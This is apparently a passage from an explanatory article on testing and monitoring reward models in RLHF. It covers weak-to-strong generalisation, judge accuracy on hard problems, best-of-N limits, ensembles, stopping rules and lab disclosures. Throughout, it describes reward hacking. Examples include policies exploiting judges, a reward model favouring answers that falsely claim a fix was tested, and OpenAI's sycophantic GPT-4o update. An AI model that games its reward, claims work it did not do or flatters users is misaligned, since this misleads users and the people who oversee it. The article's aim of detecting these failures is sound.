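Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a related problem at OpenAI. They let a weak model label every task, trained a strong model on those labels, and asked how much of the strong model's ability survived:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with true labels} - \text{weak model}}.$$

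On standard language tasks, the largest strong models often recovered more than half of the gap. Adding a training term that reinforced the strong model's own confident predictions raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap. In predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers, which is ordinary reward modelling, the strong models recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. For example, if the weak model were 60% accurate and training on true labels would give 75%, recovering 10% of the gap would give 61.5%.

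Training the strong model beforehand on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best moment brought the total to between 30% and 40%. The researchers call this stopping rule cheating because it uses the true labels.

Larger strong models copied the weak model's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although their training rewarded copying. This favours the optimists, because a human simulator would copy more mistakes as it got larger. But these experiments didn't optimise a policy against the reward models, so they don't show whether the recovered accuracy would hold up under optimisation.

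### Learning something else entirely

A reward model can also learn something other than correctness or the checker's opinion. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 pairs of datasets, trained reward models on one dataset of each pair and tested them on the other. The two datasets in some pairs were simply very different. For example, a 30-billion-parameter model trained to judge Python programs picked the better answer to questions on American history 84% of the time.

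Results were much worse on other pairs, which tested for particular mistakes. A reward model trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions preferred plainly disobedient answers when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Across all the pairs, the model chose the better answer 66% of the time, but it chose the answer to which the original language model assigned a higher probability 70% of the time. It had learned something closer to "looks like typical internet text" than to "follows the instruction". Larger models did better on the very different pairs but not on the ones designed to expose mistakes.

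The team collected 15 of the most difficult pairs into a benchmark. The best method it tested, which finds the direction in the network's internal state that separates good answers from bad ones, did no better than chance, or barely better, on 6 of the 15. This failure rate isn't typical, because the team picked pairs on which standard training had done badly. The result is still relevant because the 15 pairs included going from easy to hard programming problems and from easy to hard instructions.

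Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual experiments are too favourable to the claim that easy labels draw out a representation of truth, because the test data seldom contain a feature more prominent than truth. They ran experiments that included such features. In one, each mathematics question came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with one of them, chosen at random. In another, the statements came from politicians, so a model could sort them by political leaning instead of accuracy. One method was trained only on comparisons between numbers, a very easy task, and then tested on recognising true statements in general. No method, including this one, did reliably well, and performance fell most when the distracting feature was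 most prominent. Combining methods helped only partly.

These experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model that gave its verdicts without reasoning first. Truth may be more prominent in stronger models that reason, but those models may also detect more of the features that impress people.

### Judges on harder problems

Recent studies show that language models judge less accurately as problems get harder, though the pattern of decline varies. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve 4,444 problems and judge one another's solutions without an answer key. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

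The judges rejected a larger share of correct solutions on harder problems. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare, and their own solutions to hard problems were often wrong. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of the wrong rejections on hard problems. The judges' ability to catch wrong solutions showed no clear trend with difficulty but depended on who wrote the solution, and they rarely noticed strong models' errors.

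Even if a judge's error rates stay constant, the solutions it accepts are less likely to be correct on hard problems, where fewer solutions are correct to begin with. Suppose it accepts 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones at every level of difficulty. If 85% of solutions to easy problems are correct, then 92% of the ones it accepts are correct. If only 20% of solutions to hard problems are correct, that figure falls to 33%.

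Better judges didn't solve the problem either. On mathematics problems that the models solved 10 to 30% of the time, balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy on wrong ones) levelled off at about 0.65, however good the judge was at mathematics. On hard reasoning problems in ordinary language, it was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The judges were GPT-4o and open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Today's models are far stronger, so many of these problems will no longer be hard for them. The differences between difficulty levels are more likely to last than the exact numbers.

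Some tasks are hard to judge because information is missing. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) asked judges whether 1,100 claims were supported by a source document. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.775 and 0.795 with the document, and between 0.565 and 0.587 without it. Without the document, more capable judges did hardly any better, and judges marked 73 to 80% of the text in error-free answers as wrong. A test that supplies the sources will overestimate the accuracy of a reward model that has to work without them.

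Results on the checkable part of a task can also be a poor guide to results on the rest. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4.1 extracted formal details such as dates and parties with more than 97% accuracy, but the models' average accuracy on the substance of the cases was below 40%. Grades from another language model differed substantially from those of human examiners.

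Easy data can hide the difference between two checkers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained policies with a rule-based checker and with language models that compared each answer with an answer key. A strong language model made the most difference when the training answers were hard to verify. Someone who compared the checkers only on simple numerical answers might have chosen the one that needed less compute without noticing this difference.

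### Splitting the results by difficulty

A practitioner can start by sorting existing test data by task difficulty and reporting accuracy separately for each level. How often a range of models solves a task is a better measure of difficulty than human ratings, given how little the two agree. Within each level, correct and wrong answers need separate figures, and so do answers from weak and strong models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise allows a judge's error rates to differ between parts of an evaluation set when correcting for the judge's mistakes.

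The split shows whether the reward model gets worse over the range where ground truth exists, and how quickly. But label errors distort the results most at the hardest level. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers there are correct, and 2% of all labels are wrong. Then 49 correct answers and 19 wrong ones will be labeled correct, so a perfect reward model would appear to reject 28% of the correct answers.

The source of the labels matters even more. If the same checker labels all difficulty levels, a reward model that rewards answers for looking right to that checker will score 100% on all of them, including those where the checker is hardly better than guessing. The hard levels need labels from a more reliable source than the one that labeled the reward model's training data.

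### Predicting the next level before looking

A falling curve is useful only if the tester can predict where it goes next. To check this, the tester uses the results from the first few difficulty levels to forecast the next one, and writes down the forecast with a margin of error before seeing the actual result. The order matters because almost any result looks like the continuation of a trend once it is known.

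The shape of the curve makes a large difference. Suppose a judge with ability 3 solves a task with the Rasch probability $P$ and otherwise guesses between two options, so its accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 P$.

| Difficulty | Actual accuracy | Straight line through the first two levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 94% | 94% |
| 2 | 87% | 90% |
| 3 | 75% | 87% |
| 4 | 63% | 83% |

The straight line appears to fit at difficulty 2 because a test of 200 answers has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, but two levels later it is 20 points too high. The tester should therefore also forecast several levels ahead, especially since Kordi's results suggest that transfer to the next level is much easier than transfer across a wide gap.

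A run of successful forecasts gives some reason to trust the next one, but five successes out of five are still compatible with a method that fails 45% of the time. The method also assumes that accuracy declines smoothly. A reward for looking right can stay accurate up to the level where its checker begins to fail, then drop suddenly with no earlier sign in the curve.

### Hiding hard answers that are already known

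A tester can imitate the real situation by choosing hard tasks with known answers and treating the answers as unknown:

1. Set aside hard tasks whose answers come from experts, an answer key or later events.
2. Have weaker checkers, such as non-experts or a smaller model, label what they can, as people would have to do on tasks beyond their own ability.
3. Build the reward model, choose its settings and decide when to stop training, using only the weak labels and the easy tasks.
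4. Reveal the hard answers once, at the end.

Step 3 is easy to break without noticing, as the validation problems in Sun's experiment show. Burns and colleagues report that they checked results against the ground truth many times while developing their methods, but they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process. The answers must also be new to the reward model, so problems solved after its pretraining cutoff are safer than old exam questions.

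The most informative items are the hard answers that the weak checkers mislabeled, because a model that rewards being right disagrees with the checkers on all of them, while a model that rewards looking right to the checkers agrees on all of them. If the checkers mislabel 40 of 100 hard answers, two reward models that each judge 70 of the 100 correctly can still differ in how many of those 40 they get right.

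| | Right where the checkers were right (60) | Right where the checkers were wrong (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 60 | 10 |
| Reward model B | 42 | 28 |

Both reward models score above the checkers' 60%. But A repeats three quarters of the checkers' mistakes, which suggests that it has mostly learned to predict their judgments. B's errors are unrelated to the checkers. A policy trained on A would stand to gain more reward by misleading people than one trained on B.

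Of the four tests, this one is closest to the situation that Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe, because it includes cases where the training labels fail. It still depends on the weak checkers making the same kinds of mistakes as the people who will label the real tasks.

### Loosely analogous shifts

Clymer and colleagues suggest a test for cases where answers to the hard tasks are unavailable, and compare it to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel. The tester trains the reward model on one kind of task and tests it on another, chosen so that the change resembles the one expected in use. For example, going from school mathematics to university mathematics loosely resembles going from university mathematics to open problems.

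A single analogy proves little, so the set should include several. In some of them, correctness should conflict with another feature the model might reward instead. For example, wrong answers could be longer or more confident than right ones, or agree with an opinion in the prompt. Canavan and colleagues also include political value judgments that have no correct answer. A good reward model should give these middling scores, and extreme scores suggest that its confidence means little on questions it can't settle.

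Shifts are most useful for choosing between training methods. In the GENIES benchmark, when training and test data came from the same dataset, ordinary fine-tuning was 94% accurate and the method that reads the internal state was 86% accurate. Across the shifts, however, fine-tuning improved on an untrained baseline by only 4% and the other method by 12%, against a ceiling of about 48%. A tester who looked only at ordinary held-out accuracy would have chosen the method that transferred less well.

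The test needn't use much compute, because a smaller model's results partly predict a larger one's. Accuracy across the 69 shifts had a correlation of 0.95 between models with 13 and 30 billion parameters, and 0.74 between models with 3 and 30 billion. These models span only a tenfold range of sizes, however. The benchmark also measures average accuracy, whereas training a policy on the reward model selects for outputs that exploit the reward model's worst errors. Lyu's team found that their policies exploited their judges only on hard problems, which is a reason to run a short optimisation test after each shift as well.

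### Tasks beyond all available truth

Each of these tests eventually needs a correct answer, even if the tester hides it at first. If two reward functions agree on every task whose answer anyone can obtain and differ on all the others, they get the same score in any test that compares them with known answers. Better experts and longer waiting times make more tasks testable, but some tasks always remain untestable.

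Once tasks are too hard for people to tell good answers from bad ones, a reward for looking right stops being accurate. So if a reward model does consistently well on ten levels of difficulty that people can check, that is weaker evidence about the eleventh level if nobody can check it than if people can.

Successful tests can still be evidence that a training method tends to produce a reward model that rewards correct answers. The strength of that evidence depends on how similar the untestable tasks are to the tested ones, and Burns and colleagues give two reasons to expect differences. First, their strong models had little training in imitating weak models, but future models will be trained on enormous amounts of human writing and may imitate human mistakes very easily. Second, people have already solved and written about the tasks in today's experiments, so pretraining data contain examples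 of good answers, which may not exist for tasks that no person can do.

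## Deciding how far to rely on the reward model, and watching it in use

The evidence a developer needs before relying on a reward model depends on how hard they will optimise against it. The reward model in the earlier example gives its top scores to one kind of worthless answer, which makes up 1 in 1,000 outputs. Using it to filter data and keeping the higher-scoring half can at most double the share of worthless answers. Best-of-16 can multiply that share by at most 16. A KL limit gives a weaker guarantee. With a limit of 1 nat, worthless answers could make up 22% of outputs, whereas best-of-16 can't raise their share above 1.6%, even though its KL divergence is 1.8 nats.

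In the next table, each use also requires the checks in the rows above it.

| Use | Largest share the fault can reach | Checks that must pass | Failure that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering data once, keeping the better half | 0.2% | Held-out accuracy clearly above chance in every category of the data | Accuracy at or below chance in a category |
| Reranking up to 16 answers | 1.6% | A best-of-N curve, measured with ground truth, up to the planned N | A clear fall in true reward before that N |
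| Training with a limit of 1 nat | 22% | A search for overrated outputs, and a short training run with graded answers | A serious fault that the policy already produces and that outscores its average answer |
| Long training on tasks without ground truth | 100% | Expert-graded hard items, including some that the people who labelled the training data got wrong | The reward model repeats most of those people's mistakes |

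Errors in the reward model do limited harm only if the developer filters once. If the developer trains on the filtered data, samples from the new policy and filters again, the share of bad outputs can double each round, and ten rounds could multiply it by about 1,000. Passing every check is therefore weak evidence that the reward model will hold up over long training, and a developer who goes ahead should plan pauses for expert review from the start.

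The acceptable share of bad answers also depends on how much harm a bad answer can do. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes separate failure limits for critical decisions, customer-facing products, internal tools and experiments. A limit set before testing is harder to adjust to fit the results.

### A worked case

The company in this example and all its figures are invented. It sells database software and has a reward model that scores written answers to technical questions. It wants to sample several answers to each customer's question and send the one with the highest score. Later it may also train its language model on the scores. Before testing, it decides that no single kind of serious falsehood may appear in more than 2% of the answers it sends.

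| Difficulty | Source of the labels | Pairs | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Running the proposed fix | 400 | 87% |
| Medium | Running the proposed fix | 400 | 81% |
| Difficult | Running the proposed fix | 400 | 74% |
| Hardest | Experts | 80 | 65% |

The hardest questions ask for advice, such as how to redesign a failing system, and their answers can't be checked quickly. The company's support staff had labelled the reward model's training data, so the company asked them to judge the 80 hardest pairs too. They agreed with the experts on 50 pairs. The reward model chose correctly on 44 of those, but on only 8 of the 30 that the staff got wrong. If its errors were unrelated to theirs, it would have got about 20 of the 30 right, so on these questions it has mostly learned what convinces the support staff.

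The company then ran best-of-N on 400 new questions from the three levels it can check.

| N | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected answers that solve the problem | 52% | 63% | 67% | 69% | 70% | 66% |

The curve peaks at N = 32. The drop at N = 64 could be partly due to chance, but the company doesn't need to determine whether it is, because going from 8 samples to 32 gains only 3 points.

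Finally, an automated search found that the reward model gives very high scores to answers in which the writer claims to have tested the fix on the customer's version. The system can't test anything, so the claim is always false. The best-of-N curve missed this because such an answer can still contain a working fix. Staff read 5,000 ordinary answers and found the claim in four of them. That is 0.08%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.183%. If the reward model always picks such an answer when the sample contains one, the chance of sending it is at most

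$$1 - (1 - 0.00183)^N,$$

which is 1.5% at N = 8, 2.9% at N = 16 and 5.7% at N = 32.

The company therefore allows best-of-8 sampling, a KL divergence of about 1.2 nats, on the three checkable levels. For the hardest questions, it samples one answer and has an engineer review it. It rules out reinforcement learning for now because the KL limit would have to be about 0.03 nats to guarantee the 2% ceiling by itself, which would allow almost no training. Before using reinforcement learning, the company would have to retrain the reward model on the fault, search again and do a short trial run.

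Suppose the staff had found the false claim in 40 of the 5,000 answers instead of four. The upper bound would be 1.04%, and even best-of-2 could exceed the ceiling. The company should then not rerank at all, even though the accuracy figures, the curve and the expert grades would be unchanged.

### Fresh labels and independent measures

If the company repairs the fault and starts training, the learned reward will probably rise whether or not the answers improve. People who can't see the scores should therefore grade a sample of the current policy's answers at regular intervals.

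Between those checks, simple counts can show how the policy's outputs are changing. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared trained policies' outputs with the human comparisons behind their reward models. In one set of comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training, roughly 50% of the policy's answers were. In another task, summaries doubled in length, and policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries that left out numbers. These counts show that the policy has moved away from the answers people judged, so they are a good guide to which outputs to grade next. They don't prove that quality fell, since a list may be the better format.

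A developer can also test what the policy is trying to achieve. OpenAI describes a method that trains a model to believe that its grader favors one thing and its user or developer wants another. If the model then follows the grader, that is evidence of reward-seeking. If the model were trained only on what the grader favors, the result would be ambiguous, because the model might assume that the user wants the same thing.

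### What disagreement between reward models reveals

Another common safeguard is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Eisenstein's team trained 25 for each task and model size by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained models five times. The reward models had nearly identical accuracy on held-out data, but two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. They agreed even less during reinforcement learning.

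Combining five reward models into an ensemble improved best-of-N selection of summaries. Judged by a larger reward model trained on the same data, the average single model's picks beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3%, and one whose members also differed in pretraining reached 90%. Evaluation with an outside language model showed more over-optimisation than the larger reward model did. The list-writing, the longer summaries and the missing numbers also appeared with ensembles, because every member rewarded them.

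*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives the mathematics. If $J$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\Big), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2(1-\rho)\,\frac{J-1}{J}.$$

Adding judges reduces only the part of the variance that they don't share, and disagreement measures only that part. The scores alone can't reveal the shared part, because if all the judges overrate an answer by the same amount, their scores are the same as if the answer were that much better. Detecting this error requires outside evidence of quality.

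In the paper's audit, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.56 between judges, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8. When five judges together picked the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems, they picked correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. No more complex weighting clearly beat the plain mean. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy against several evaluators at once. The reward curve was smoother than with one evaluator, but late in training the combined reward still rose while accuracy fell.

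Rising disagreement is therefore a good reason to grade more answers. Low disagreement isn't a reason to grade fewer.

### A stopping rule set in advance

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) test a simple rule that stops training after an independent evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeps the best checkpoint. They simulated a platform running many training jobs. Of the runs that used a reward model, they set 60% to over-optimise and 40% to keep improving.

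| Rule | Over-optimising runs stopped | Healthy runs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in the evaluation score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| A fixed point in the run (50% or 65%) | 100% | 64.5% |

Evaluating after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computing time, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%. The rule almost never took effect when it required four consecutive falls.

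The false-alarm rate is low because the simulated healthy runs improved until the end, which made two falls in a row unusual. Real runs often level off. If quality is constant and the scores vary only by independent noise, any three successive scores show two falls in a row one time in six, and ten evaluations include at least one such sequence 77% of the time. A better rule would also require the fall to exceed the noise. For example, a developer could stop when graded quality is at least 0.2 standard deviations below the best checkpoint at two successive checks. With 400 independent answers per check, two checks of an unchanged policy would differ by that much in a given direction only about 0.2% of the time. The chosen checkpoint then needs another test on new prompts.

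Signals that need no new labels can prompt an earlier check of the reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training when its own detection statistic indicated reward hacking. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies better than ones trained with a KL penalty on a standard reward model. Before training began, Deng and colleagues used their simulator to order the prompts and identify risky ones. They report that these changes delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% in real runs. They also found that moving from easy to hard prompts made hacking worse, so a developer who trains in that order should check more often.

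### Does an updated reward model need fresh validation?

Instead of stopping, a developer can update the reward. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this every five training steps. Its reward system consists of written criteria, ways of turning judgments into scores, and rules for combining the scores. At each update, a language model called the designer examines recent answers and their rewards, looks for a weakness and proposes several changes. EvoRS then scores the same answers with the current version and every candidate, and keeps the current version unless a candidate is better. For example, at step 25 of one writing run, the designer identified text that read like a template, and the chosen revision penalised placeholders and unsupported details.

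The next table gives results for role-play. The hacking rate counts patterns that the researchers defined before comparing methods and hid from the designer.

| Reward system | Quality | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 60.9 | 6.1 |
| Fixed criteria, two methods | 59.9–60.0 | 7.4–8.5 |
| Changing criteria, two methods | 58.6–59.6 | 8.8–9.6 |
| EvoRS | 65.7 | 5.3 |
| Final EvoRS version, used from the start | 60.6 | – |

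Updating only the criteria didn't help here, since both methods that did so ended below the starting policy. The gains in writing were smaller. EvoRS scored 57.0, compared with 54.9 for the starting policy and 56.2 to 56.5 for the other methods. Three language models judged the quality, so people might rank the methods differently.

The bottom row shows that the version EvoRS had reached by the end of training brought no improvement when the researchers used it from the start. A reward system that suits a policy at one stage may not suit it at another, so passing a check on the policy's earlier answers is weak evidence that the system would pass on its current ones.

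The replay in EvoRS can't substitute for validation because it doesn't compare a candidate's scores with human grades. It checks only that the candidate runs, still separates the answers and does no worse on several automatic diagnostics. For the step-25 revision, it used 48 answers to 12 prompts. A sample of 48 independent answers would miss a fault present in 6% of answers about 5% of the time, and would miss rarer faults more often. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots. Repeated revisions could make this worse without outside evidence.

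An updated reward model needs fresh validation, but not the whole programme each time. After a small revision, the developer can rerun the old comparisons and the tests for known faults, then have people grade a new sample of current answers. A change in how scores are calculated or combined justifies another optimisation test, because it can alter which answers score highest. The reserved hard items should stay out of these routine checks, since a 120-step run with a revision every five steps could otherwise use them in up to 24 decisions.

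### What laboratories have disclosed

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the Chinese company MiniMax's report on its reasoning model, describes reward models that preferred longer answers even when shorter ones might have been better. The developers varied the training data, added adversarial examples and refined the architecture, but offline checks and fixes often failed to keep the bias from affecting reinforcement learning. The company now watches during training for answers that get longer without solving more tasks, and recalibrates the reward model as soon as it detects this. The report gives no thresholds for this and doesn't explain how the company tests the recalibrated model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports reward hacking with a reward model for helpfulness, along with worse performance on complex reasoning tasks.

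The most detailed account of a failed decision is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025, the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

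Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. The user trial was a poor safeguard partly because it also relied on thumbs ratings and users' preferences. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good.

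OpenAI's later problem with ChatGPT mentioning goblins too often shows why each mode of use should be monitored separately. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other modes combined, a difference that an overall average would largely hide. OpenAI removed the reward responsible and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and employees soon noticed the same habit in that model.
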